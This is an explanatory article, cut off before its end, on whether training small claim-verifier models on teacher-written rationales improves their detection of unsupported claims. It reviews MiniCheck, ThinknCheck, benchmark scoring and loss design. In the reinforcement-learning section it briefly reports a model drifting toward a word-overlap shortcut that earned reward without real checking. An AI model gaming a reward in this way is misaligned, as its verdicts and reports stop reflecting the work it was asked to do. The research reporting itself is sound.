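# Rationale supervision for small language-model verifiers: does training on explanations improve the detection of unsupported claims?

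## What does a claim verifier do, and how is it scored?

A claim verifier is a model that reads a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. Developers mostly use verifiers to check another language model's output. A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, or a program that summarises a meeting, will sometimes add things its source does not contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a summarisation test by the company Vectara in which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI still had error rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent in October 2026.

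A claim verifier can be a large general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a much smaller model trained only for this task. The small model's training examples may contain just verdicts, or also written step-by-step justifications (rationales), usually from a larger model. Without a precise task and a trustworthy score, it is hard to tell whether rationales make the small model better at catching unsupported claims.

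Take an invented document of two sentences:

> The Marlow Street library closed on 3 March for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take eight weeks and has moved the children's reading group to the town hall.

"The children's reading group has moved to the town hall" is a supported claim. "The council expects the repairs to take six months" contradicts the document, and "The repairs will cost £200,000" is absent from it. Verifiers of this kind give only two verdicts, so both of these claims count as unsupported. The cost figure may well be right, but the verifier judges a claim only by what the document establishes.

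Some claims can be verified only by combining facts. For example, the closing date and the eight weeks together support the claim "The roof work should be finished before May."

### Why use a small model?

The main reason to use a small model is cost, because checking one answer can take many calls to the verifier. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) give the example of a biography of 110 to 150 words, which contains 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. They paid $107 to run GPT-4 on a test set of 13,000 claims, and about 24 cents in computing time to run their own small model on the same set.

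Large models have improved since then, but the price gap remains. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking a thousand claims at $8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about five cents for Jev, a commercial general-purpose model that picks from a fixed set of answers and writes no text. At Astra's price, checking that one short biography costs more than a dollar.

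Privacy is another reason to use a small verifier. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines, without sending the document or the claim to an outside provider.

Small verifiers are also cheap enough for uses where a large model would be too expensive. They can filter out unsupported sentences before a user sees them. They can also supply the reward when developers train another model to stay close to its sources, which requires scoring a huge number of outputs. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, call large models impractical for that job. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that this sort of training is robust to wrong rewards, so the verifier may not need to be very accurate. However, its HealthBench experiments used verifiers to grade answers to health questions, not to check claims against a document.

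"Small" here means roughly 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers usually make a verifier of this size by fine-tuning, which means further training a model that already handles general text on examples of the task. This training adjusts the parameters to make the correct output more probable. In label-only training, the correct output is only the verdict. The finished verifier outputs yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1 that a cutoff (normally 0.5) turns into a verdict.

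### Balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor score for this task because most claims in real use are supported. Researchers therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims passed ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims flagged ÷ all unsupported claims)

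Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are supported and the other 100 are not. One verifier passes every claim without checking, while another does some checking.

| Verifier | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Checks each claim | 810 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 88% | 80% |

By plain accuracy the useless verifier wins. Balanced accuracy puts it at 50%, which is also what coin-flipping would earn.

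The score still doesn't show what share of a verifier's flags are wrong. The working verifier in the table scores 80%, but 90 of its 160 flags, more than half, are false alarms (supported claims flagged as unsupported). Someone reading through those flags would probably not guess that the score is so high. The verifier also makes 30 misses (unsupported claims let through).

Two verifiers can also have about the same balanced accuracy but make quite different mistakes. Do Rosario and Atef tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims and measured balanced accuracies of 73.3% and 73.8%, a statistical tie. But Jev missed 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra missed 14.1%. That difference matters more than the tie to anyone who wants a verifier to catch unsupported claims.

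### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Most of the scores in this field come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled from ten existing datasets and that now includes eleven. Each item is a document, a claim and a human label. The claims include sentences from summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings, sentences from chatbot and search-engine answers, and Wikipedia statements paired with the sources they cite. Language models wrote most of the claims, and the errors are the models' own because the benchmark leaves out datasets where researchers planted mistakes. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the page that introduced the benchmark's public ranking, describes the annotators as experts, but Seo and colleagues judged about 16% of a sample drawn from the benchmark's datasets and three others to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

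The test set has 29,320 claims, 78% of which are supported. In RAGTruth, the dataset added last, 92% are supported, so a verifier that labels every claim as supported would have a plain accuracy of 92% there.

The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each of the eleven datasets, then takes the unweighted average, so each dataset counts equally regardless of size. When Do Rosario and Atef pooled all of Jev's verdicts instead, its score rose from 73.3% to 79.3% without a change in any answer.

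The overall average also gives a few claims a lot of weight. RAGTruth supplies more than half of the test claims but counts for only one eleventh of the score. AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims, so getting one more of them right adds about 0.08 points to the average, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring systems at the top.

### MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* is the standard example of label-only training. Tang and colleagues thought that earlier small verifiers overlooked individual facts inside a long claim and could not combine information from different sentences. One of their examples is the claim that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control but experts disagree. The expert in the source disputes the point about labour but concedes the one about weather, so one of the claim's four facts is unsupported, which makes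 the whole claim unsupported.

No large set of training examples with this structure existed, so they used GPT-4 to build one. One of their two methods starts with a claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a pair of sentences that establish it only when combined. For the library claim, the pair might be that work began on 3 March and that it should take eight weeks. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the pairs, which gives a supported example. To create an unsupported example, it rewrites the document with one sentence left out. They keep this example only if a further GPT-4 check finds that the fact no longer follows.

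The researchers also recombine the facts into shorter claims. A document that has lost half the evidence for one fact still supports a claim about the others. The same claim can therefore be supported by one document and unsupported by another, so a model cannot learn the answer from the claim's wording and has to check every fact against the document.

The other method starts from human-written documents so that the training text looks more like real text. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete the document's sentences one at a time and have each fact in the summary checked again. They also test each summary sentence against the other two thirds, where any support is likely to be indirect.

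The two methods together produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues trained three verifiers on them, two with 355 million parameters and one with 770 million. For the largest, MiniCheck-FT5, they also used 21,000 examples from ANLI, an older dataset of sentence pairs. MiniCheck-FT5 scored 74.7% on the original ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4.

Tang and colleagues also report a score of 61.4% for a verifier with the same base model, Flan-T5-large, fine-tuned on the full ANLI set of 163,000 examples. Changing the training examples therefore made a difference of about 13 points, with no rationales in the training. When a verifier trained on explanations beats an older one, the explanations may have had little to do with the gain if its developers also changed the documents and claims.

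Some evidence suggests that MiniCheck-FT5 checks the separate facts in a claim. Splitting each claim into its facts at test time and checking them one by one lowered its score by 1.4 points, which is roughly what one would expect if training had already taught the model to do this internally.

Label-only training can still depend on a larger model. GPT-4 wrote the documents in one method and the summary sentences in the other, and it helped decide the labels, but the small model was not trained on GPT-4's reasons.

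After the paper, the company Bespoke Labs made a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model InternLM 2.5 on about 35,000 examples. Some came from ANLI, and Llama 3.1 405B generated the rest. The model answers "Yes" or "No". It reached the top of the leaderboard with an average of 77.4%, ahead of general-purpose models many times its size. The leaderboard's maintainers attribute this to how Bespoke Labs selected its data, but the company has not disclosed its method.

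### What has passed it since

MiniCheck-7B no longer leads the leaderboard. The first six rows below show the highest averages on the leaderboard when Hobbs and Hinson checked it on 15 November 2026. The other rows, which include FactCG, a small label-only verifier from 2025, come from a comparison in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026).

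| Verifier | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not listed | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra | not listed | 78.5% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | not listed | 75.9% |
| FactCG | 0.4 billion | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.8 billion | 75.0% |
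| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 74.5% |

The top six are all "decision models", a type that several companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer, with no text. The nimble models come from Bespoke Labs, the company behind MiniCheck-7B. An earlier nimble model, *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, is a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B.

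These models show that a verifier can rank first in the table without writing out any reasoning before its verdict. They are weaker evidence for label-only training, since a model that outputs only probabilities may still have been trained on rationales.

The gains since MiniCheck-7B are also modest. The leader scores 2.1 points higher with almost four times the parameters, and nimble-v4, the nearest in size, scores 0.4 points higher. Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines three models, which scored 79.51% with a 95% confidence interval about two points wide. Judging by that interval, a gap of 0.4 points is very weak evidence of a real difference.

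Progress has been uneven across the datasets too. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by specialists, MiniCheck-7B scored 59.2% and the six leaders score between 59.0% and 60.6%. FactCG, the smallest model in the table, has the best AggreFact-CNN score on the leaderboard itself, 70.1%, but this may be partly due to luck because the dataset has only 57 unsupported claims.

A small model trained only on verdicts can match or beat much larger general-purpose models of its own generation, and two years later it is still within a few points of the best. However, it cannot tell a user which part of a claim is wrong. Tang and colleagues list this among MiniCheck's limitations and suggest explanations as a next step. They add that a model must be able to spot errors before anyone can rely on its explanations of them.

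## How is a verifier trained on explanations instead of labels alone?

Rationale supervision changes what the small model has to write during training. Take the library document again, with the claim "The council expects the repairs to take six months." In label-only training, the correct output is the word "No". With rationale supervision it might be this:

> The document says the council expects the work to take eight weeks. The claim says six months. Eight weeks is about two months, so the document contradicts the claim. Verdict: No.

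Every training example needs a written explanation. Paid annotators can write them, but this is slow and expensive for tens of thousands of examples, so developers usually use a larger model, called the teacher.

### The usual recipe

ThinknCheck, a verifier with one billion parameters, shows the recipe in a simple form. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, started with the 30,400 document-claim pairs in the development set of LLM-AggreFact. They then took three steps:

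1. The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read each document and claim without seeing the label. The prompt told it to use only the facts in the document, to describe its thinking briefly, step by step, and to finish with YES or NO.
2. The researchers compared the teacher's verdict with the label and dropped the example if the two differed. This left 24,100 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the small model, a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 1B, to write the teacher's rationale and then the verdict.

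They also read 100 of the rationales and found them accurate. They did not use reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, a larger model, because it was too wordy.

Some developers show the teacher the correct label and ask it to justify that label. Every example then gets a rationale that agrees with its label, so no examples have to be filtered out. But a capable model can write a convincing justification for almost any label, including a wrong one.

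### What the filter removes

A rationale that argues for the wrong verdict would mislead the small model, so it makes sense to filter the rationales. But the teacher can disagree with a label because the teacher is wrong, the label is wrong, or the claim is ambiguous. The filter in ThinknCheck removed about 21% of the examples, and Rao and colleagues did not investigate which of these causes was responsible.

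The best indication comes from Seo and colleagues, who checked human labels by running four large models on 1,749 claims. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the claims. The researchers kept only the disagreements in which three other model judges all approved of the disagreeing model's reasoning, which left 344, and checked those by hand. They found 159 ambiguous claims, 117 wrong labels and 68 model errors.

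So in four out of five of these well-argued disagreements, the model was not clearly wrong. The share is probably lower in a filter like ThinknCheck's, because GPT-4o-mini is weaker than those four models and no judges had screened out its poor reasoning. Still, the filter likely removes a good number of bad labels, which is useful in itself.

Filtering out the teacher's mistakes also removes claims that the teacher found too hard. Nearly half of the 68 model errors came from missing a fine detail in the claim. A verifier needs practice on such claims, but a student trained on the filtered data sees fewer of them.

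The filter is also weak because it checks only whether the teacher's verdict matches the label, not whether the reasoning is sound. With only two possible verdicts, a teacher that guesses at random will match the label half the time, so a bad rationale gets through much more easily than in a task like arithmetic, where lucky guesses are rare.

Other methods waste fewer examples. *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on toxic-content classifiers, keeps the examples that the teacher gets wrong but trains on their labels alone. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) repair the reasoning instead. The small model being trained first drafts reasoning to answer questions from several documents. When a draft reaches the wrong answer, a larger model receives the right answer and corrects the reasoning against the documents.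 Without this repair, performance fell by only 0.7 points on the dataset used for training, but by about 6 points on each of two other datasets.

Filtering also affects comparisons between verifiers. If one verifier trains on 24,100 filtered examples with rationales and another on all 30,400 with labels only, some of the difference between them comes from the filtering. Rao and colleagues avoided this by training their label-only version on the filtered set.

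### The training objectives

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning reduces the loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1.

Write x for the document and claim, y for the verdict, and r for a rationale of T tokens. If the verdict is one token, the label-only loss is:

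L(label) = −log p(y | x)

For a rationale followed by a verdict, the conventional loss is the average over all the tokens:

L(sequence) = −[log p(r₁ | x) + log p(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log p(y | x, r)] ÷ (T + 1)

With a rationale of 120 tokens, the verdict is one token out of 121 and gets 0.8% of the weight in the loss. Suppose the rationale tokens have an average loss of 0.5 and the model guesses the verdict at chance, for a loss of 0.69 on that token. If the model then learns to give the right verdict with 95% confidence, the overall loss falls only from 0.502 to 0.496. Slightly better wording throughout the rationale would reduce it by the same amount.

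*Balanced Thinking* (2026), a paper on models that read images as well as text, describes a wrong answer as "drowned out" by the loss on the reasoning. Its remedy is to shift weight from the reasoning to the answer as training goes on. A simpler remedy averages the two parts separately and then combines them:

L(weighted) = (1 − λ) × average loss on the rationale + λ × average loss on the verdict

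*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) sets λ to 0.5, which would raise the verdict's share in the example from 0.8% to 50%. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026), introduced this kind of blended loss and got better results with it than with the plain average.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance by keeping the training texts fixed and changing only the weights. On the dataset they trained on, the plain average scored 59.2%, compared with 58.4% when the answer got extra weight. The extra weight raised the score by 3.4 points on one of two other datasets and made almost no difference on the other. Putting all the weight on the answer lowered the scores on those two datasets by 15 to 27 points.

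The plain average may work better than expected from the arithmetic, because a good rationale nearly determines the verdict. After "so the document contradicts the claim", the word "No" is easy to predict. The model makes the hard decision earlier, when it writes "contradicts", and the loss on the rationale covers that word.

The multi-task loss avoids the choice between the two formats. For each training example, Seo and colleagues prepared a direct answer and a reasoned answer, and they averaged the two losses:

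L(multi-task) = ½ × L(label) + ½ × L(sequence)

The ClearCheck verifier can run in direct mode or in reasoning mode. If each loss is averaged over its own tokens, the verdict gets just over half of the total weight. If the training software instead pools all 122 tokens, the two verdict tokens get only 1.6% of the weight, which undoes most of the rebalancing.

### From e-SNLI to Distilling Step-by-Step

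Training on explanations is older than today's large language models. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) paid online workers to explain the labels in SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence establishes the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The task resembles verifying a claim against a one-sentence document. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the worker explained that holding a stick takes a hand.

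The researchers had to decide how to weight the two losses, because the loss on the explanation was much larger than the loss on the label. They tried nine weights and settled on 0.6 for the label and 0.4 for the explanation.

Their first model chose a label and then explained it. Its labels were right 83.96% of the time, compared with 84.01% for the same network trained on labels alone, so training on explanations barely changed accuracy. Another version wrote the explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from that explanation without seeing the two sentences. Accuracy fell to 81.6%, but the explanations improved. The researchers graded them by hand and judged 50% correct, compared with 35% for the first model. With a stronger network, 64% were correct.

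A network given the human-written explanations recovered the label 96.8% of the time, so most of the lost accuracy probably came from mistakes in the explanations that the model wrote itself.

These were small networks without the general language training that today's verifiers start from, so the lack of a gain in 2018 is weak evidence about current models. By 2023, researchers could use a large language model as the teacher. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models on rationales from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The smallest T5 model had 220 million parameters.

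One method treats the label and the rationale as two separate tasks. A prefix on the input determines which one the model produces, and the loss is the label loss plus a weighted rationale loss. This differs slightly from ClearCheck's multi-task loss because the second task's output is the rationale alone, with no verdict after it. In use, the model receives only the label prefix, so it gives the label without writing a rationale first.

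The table gives the accuracy (%) of the 220-million-parameter model. CQA consists of commonsense questions and SVAMP of arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale, then label, as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Label and rationale as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The largest gain, 6 points, is on ANLI, which was also used to train MiniCheck. When predicting the label and generating the explanation were separate tasks, training on an eighth of the e-SNLI examples beat label-only training on the full set. With a weaker teacher of 20 billion parameters, the gain on ANLI was still 4.6 points.

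The middle row is surprising because the same rationales had almost no effect on accuracy when the model had to write them before the label, and they slightly reduced it on two of the datasets. The cause could be the low weight on the label or mistakes in the small model's own rationales, but we can't distinguish between these explanations from this experiment.

### Verdict first or rationale first?

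A language model writes from left to right, so each token depends only on the tokens before it. The verdict therefore depends on the rationale only in a rationale-first format. In a verdict-first format, a user who only wants the verdict can stop generation before the rationale.

Small models can be more accurate when they are trained to give the label before the rationale, even though the rationale-first format lets them work things out before they answer. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models on three sets of commonsense questions, with rationales from the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, accuracy was 64.9% with labels only, 69.9% with the rationale first and 73.2% with the label first. Label-first training was the most accurate in all nine combinations.

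Shuffling the words of each rationale lowered average accuracy only to 72.0% when the label came first. When the rationale came first, accuracy fell to 32.7%, presumably because the model had to produce scrambled text before it could answer.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a paper on classifiers that flag unsafe prompts, reviews several such studies and also concludes that the evidence favours putting the label first. One reason it gives is that mistakes in the rationale can't affect a label the model has already given.

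Rationales cause a further problem when the teacher has seen the label before writing them. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) used such rationales to train models to predict disease from patient records. When the rationale came before the label, the model trained on rationales written with knowledge of the answer, but in use it had to write its own without that knowledge. This order made the predictions worse, and putting the label first, with the same rationale text, restored performance.

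None of these experiments used long documents. Written reasoning could help more with those, because a verifier may have to combine facts from different parts of a meeting transcript, while commonsense questions often need only one or two steps. Developers also haven't settled on one format; ThinknCheck puts the rationale first.

### Four combinations of training and use

A verifier can learn from rationales without writing any when it is in use, as the models in *Distilling Step-by-Step* did. How it trained and how it answers are therefore separate choices, which gives four combinations:

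| Training | Use | What the verifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Direct mode | Gives the verdict at once, as it practised | MiniCheck |
| Label-only | Reasoning mode | Has to write a rationale, which it never practised | Rare |
| Rationale supervision | Direct mode | Gives the verdict at once, after training on rationales | ClearCheck in direct mode |
| Rationale supervision | Reasoning mode | Writes a rationale, then the verdict | ThinknCheck |

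Different comparisons between these answer different questions:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Label-only training against rationale supervision, both in direct mode | The effect of learning from explanations |
| One verifier with rationale supervision, in direct mode and in reasoning mode | The effect of writing an explanation before answering |
| Label-only training in direct mode against rationale supervision in reasoning mode | Both effects added together |

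Suppose a label-only verifier has a balanced accuracy of 70%, and a verifier trained with rationale supervision scores 73% in direct mode and 74% in reasoning mode. Learning from explanations then added three points, and writing them out added one more. Someone who measured only the 70% and the 74% might conclude that the verifier must write out its reasoning every time, and would generate many more tokens per claim to gain one point. The headline comparison in *ThinknCheck* combines the two effects in this way.

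The first comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. Li and colleagues specify the same questions, documents, labels, starting model, training settings and number of updates, with only the reasoning removed. The amount of text can't be the same, because the rationales are extra text. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) also keeps the settings the same for both kinds of training. Even this may favour one side, since settings that suit outputs of 120 tokens may be poor for outputs of one token.

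The second comparison needs a verifier trained in both modes, or one trained to put the verdict first. A verifier trained only to write the rationale first has no practice giving an immediate verdict, so a low score in direct mode may only reflect the unfamiliar format. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) covers training in both orders and testing with and without written reasoning.

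The remaining combination, label-only training with reasoning mode, is hard to measure properly. *TLRD* (2026), a paper on predictions from tables of data, reports that models often lost the ability to explain their predictions after label-only training. When the researchers asked for an explanation, many outputs were malformed or still contained only the label. One model with 12 billion parameters did worse on a dating-profile dataset than it had before any fine-tuning. A low score for this combination may reflect damage to the model's ability to write explanations, so it would be weak evidence about the value of reasoning.

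### Why might rationales help?

One hypothesis is that rationales are a richer training signal than labels. The verdict "No" gives the model at most one bit of information about the example. It doesn't show whether the unsupported part of the library claim is the council, the repairs or the six months, so the model has to learn this from many examples, while a rationale identifies the unsupported part directly. If this hypothesis is right, the gain should appear even in direct mode, and the results from Hsieh and colleagues and from Wadhwa and colleagues are consistent with this.

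It is less clear what the model learns from the explanations. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words from each rationale, placed after the label, worked as well as the whole text. For the library claim, these might be "eight weeks" and "six months". But *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) found that classifiers improved even when random words replaced the explanations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having to produce a longer output, whatever it says.

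*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* proposes two useful controls. One replaces the explanation after the label with an uninformative sentence of the same length, and the other replaces it with an explanation from a different example. The paper reports finding no study that had run either control with the label first.

Another hypothesis is that writing a rationale gives the model extra computation before it answers. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so a 120-token rationale adds 120 rounds of processing, and the model can use the intermediate results it has written. A verifier could write down the closing date, add the eight weeks, and compare the result with May. If so, the gain should appear only in reasoning mode, and mostly on claims that combine several facts.

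Wadhwa and colleagues tested part of this by training GPT-2, a small older model, to produce meaningless filler tokens before the label. As filler tokens were added, accuracy rose, levelled off at about 11 tokens and eventually declined, never reaching the level achieved with real rationales. Extra processing therefore seems to help somewhat, but it can't account for the whole gain. The experiment did not test whether storing intermediate results helps, which may be the more useful half of the hypothesis, because filler tokens could not hold them.

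The last hypothesis is that training on rationales discourages shortcuts. Supported claims often reuse the document's words, so a verifier can get a decent score by measuring word overlap. But unsupported claims often reuse them too, and this verifier would pass "The council expects the repairs to take six months", which shares most of its words with the document. Measuring overlap is not enough to write a correct rationale for that claim, because the rationale has to mention the eight weeks.

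Camburu and colleagues provide direct evidence that explanations are harder to guess than labels. They trained networks that saw only the second sentence of each pair, so any correct answer had to come from giveaway patterns in its wording. On 100 test pairs, the networks got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations.

This shows that a model can't easily produce good explanations by relying on word overlap, but a model trained on explanations could learn to write decent ones and still base its verdicts on overlap. Rao and colleagues found that wrongly relying on overlapping words was still ThinknCheck's most common type of error on LLM-AggreFact.

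If rationales do weaken shortcuts, the gain should be largest on unfamiliar data, where the shortcuts no longer work. Li and colleagues report something like this for question answering. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on one dataset and tested it on that dataset and on others. Answer-only training raised its score on the training dataset from 34.2% to 56.2% but lowered its score on a second dataset from 51.6% to 47.9%. Training on the model's own correct reasoning gave 42.6% on the training dataset and 52.1% on the second. For three other small models, answer-only training also scored higher than reasoning training on the familiar dataset and lower on the unfamiliar one.

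However, the models trained on reasoning also wrote it out during the test, so this comparison again mixes the effect of training on reasoning with the effect of writing it out. A cleaner test would have both verifiers answer directly, without writing out any reasoning, and count how often each misses unsupported claims that copy the document's wording.

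## Did explanations add twenty points to a one-billion-parameter verifier?

ThinknCheck is the most striking evidence for rationale supervision. Rao and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact for the version trained on rationales, and 57.5% for one trained on the same examples without them. If explanations caused that 20.6-point gap, they matter more than the better training examples that gave MiniCheck about 13 points. But there are good reasons to think the 57.5% is too low and that this accounts for most of the gap.

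### The experiment

Both versions start from Gemma 3 1B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which brings the model to about half a gigabyte. Rao and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained small add-on matrices, a common method called LoRA, in one pass over the data. They held back a fifth of the 24,100 filtered examples as a development set, leaving about 19,300 for training.

The two training prompts are nearly identical, but only one has the model write its reasoning before answering YES or NO. Each fine-tuned version then answers the test claims in its training format. Rao and colleagues also tested Gemma without fine-tuning, once with an immediate answer and once with a prompt to reason first.

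The table gives the main results as percentages. The first two columns show balanced accuracy and the last shows plain accuracy on a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so chance is 50% in every column.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained, direct mode | 55.7 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained, reasoning mode | 51.4 | – | – |
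| Label-only version | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Asking the untrained model to reason lowered its score almost to chance. A model this small apparently can't produce useful reasoning on request, although Rao and colleagues tried only one prompt and note that other prompts might work better. Compared with the untrained model's score when it answered directly, label-only training added 1.8 points and training on rationales added 22.4.

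### Scientific claims and arithmetic

SciFact pairs scientific claims with the abstracts of research papers. ThinknCheck's training data included no SciFact examples, so Rao and colleagues use the dataset to test whether the verifier works in an unfamiliar field. They report that ThinknCheck scores 14.7 points higher than MiniCheck-7B, and they take the label-only version's very low score as confirmation that reasoning enables the verifier to generalize to new material.

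The researchers built GSMClaims themselves from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. GPT-4o turned each problem into a short document and two claims, one with the correct result and one with a plausible wrong number. To give an invented example, a document might say that a baker fills 12 trays with 6 rolls each, and the two claims would be that she bakes 72 rolls and that she bakes 62. The set has 2,634 claims. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found almost no errors.

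ThinknCheck scored 52.2% here, only 2.8 points more than the label-only version, even though written reasoning should be especially useful when the verifier has to calculate something before it can answer. With 2,634 claims, chance alone can move a score by about two points in either direction, so ThinknCheck's result is barely distinguishable from random guessing. Training on rationales about news summaries and meeting transcripts evidently didn't teach it arithmetic.

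Rao and colleagues then added 614 SciFact examples and 398 GSMClaims examples to the original data and trained another version, ThinknCheck-Science. Its score on GSMClaims rose by 8.8 points to 61.0%. They made GSMClaims from the test questions of GSM8K and do not say whether they removed the 398 training claims before testing. If those claims stayed in the test and the verifier had memorised all of them, that alone would raise the score by about 7 points. Complete memorisation in one pass is unlikely, but the 61.0% is hard to interpret until someone rules out an overlap between the training and test claims.

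The new version also gained 1.1 points on LLM-AggreFact, which is odd because the added examples make up only about 4% of the data and come from other fields. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that specialised training also helps general verification. The gain could equally be ordinary variation between training runs. If so, ThinknCheck's 0.7-point lead over MiniCheck-7B is also within that variation.

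### Reinforcement learning

Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs instead of copying a teacher's. They used a variant of GRPO. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

An answer gained half a point if it gave a rationale followed by a verdict, and lost half a point otherwise. The larger part of the score depended on whether the verdict was right, with an unsupported claim counting 3.7 times as much as a supported one. The researchers chose these weights to offset the shortage of unsupported claims. With them, a verifier that always answered YES would have gained and lost equal amounts for its verdicts.

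Reinforcement learning on the untrained model gave 52.6%, which is worse than no training. On a model already fine-tuned on rationales, it gave 74.2%, below ThinknCheck's 78.1%. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had drifted towards answering YES whenever a claim reused the document's phrases. The weights could remove the benefit of always answering YES, but they couldn't prevent this drift, because relying on word overlap gives the right answer often enough to earn a reward and the score didn't depend on the quality of the rationale.

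The comparison between 74.2% and 78.1% may not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The paper's appendix says that reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint called "SFT-400", probably a model after 400 steps of fine-tuning. With batches of 16, a full pass takes about 1,200 steps, so this model may have been only a third of the way through. Rao and colleagues don't give its score, and reinforcement learning may have improved on it. They ran only 400 steps of reinforcement learning and describe the result as a negative finding about one configuration, which seems right.

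### What ThinknCheck gets wrong

The most common errors differ a lot between the three test sets. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common error is relying on word overlap, at 5.3%, and failing to combine pieces of evidence accounts for another 4.6%. In 41.4% of the errors on SciFact, the verifier is too cautious and rejects a claim that the abstract supports. Another 32.8% involve negation or time.

Arithmetic mistakes probably affect 43.2% of all claims in GSMClaims, although Rao and colleagues call this figure a share of the verifier's errors. Added to the figures for word overlap (3.9%) and negation or time (0.9%), it comes to 48.0%, almost exactly the verifier's overall error rate of 47.8%. If the figures are shares of all claims, arithmetic causes about nine in ten of the errors.

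The researchers also looked at whether longer rationales go with better verdicts. They sorted the LLM-AggreFact test claims by the length of ThinknCheck's rationale, divided them into ten equal groups and calculated the balanced accuracy of each. Accuracy was highest at middling lengths and lower for shorter and longer rationales.

With the shortest rationales, the verifier answered YES more often than YES appeared in the labels, so it tended to miss unsupported claims. These rationales often accompanied word-overlap errors. With the longest rationales, it answered YES too rarely and flagged supported claims as unsupported.

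Rao and colleagues say explicitly that length is not the cause, because harder claims tend to get longer rationales. A claim that depends on five scattered sentences would be difficult to check however long the rationale was. The result therefore doesn't show that developers should aim for medium-length rationales. Measuring the effect of length itself would require training or prompting the verifier to write both short and long rationales for the same claims.

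### Is the label-only score believable?

Rao and colleagues gave both versions the same starting model, filtered examples and training settings, so neither the choice of Gemma nor the filtering can explain the gap. They also tested its significance with a paired bootstrap, which draws 10,000 random samples from the 29,300 test claims and scores every verifier on each sample. All the differences they report were significant at the 5% level, and a gap of 20 points on so many claims is not due to luck in the choice of claims.

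However, the bootstrap takes the trained models and their answers as given, so a fault in one model's training or answer format could also produce a significant gap. Repeated training runs would show how much the scores vary, but Rao and colleagues report only one score for each version.

The doubts that follow are inferences from the published numbers and settings, and Rao and colleagues do not raise them.

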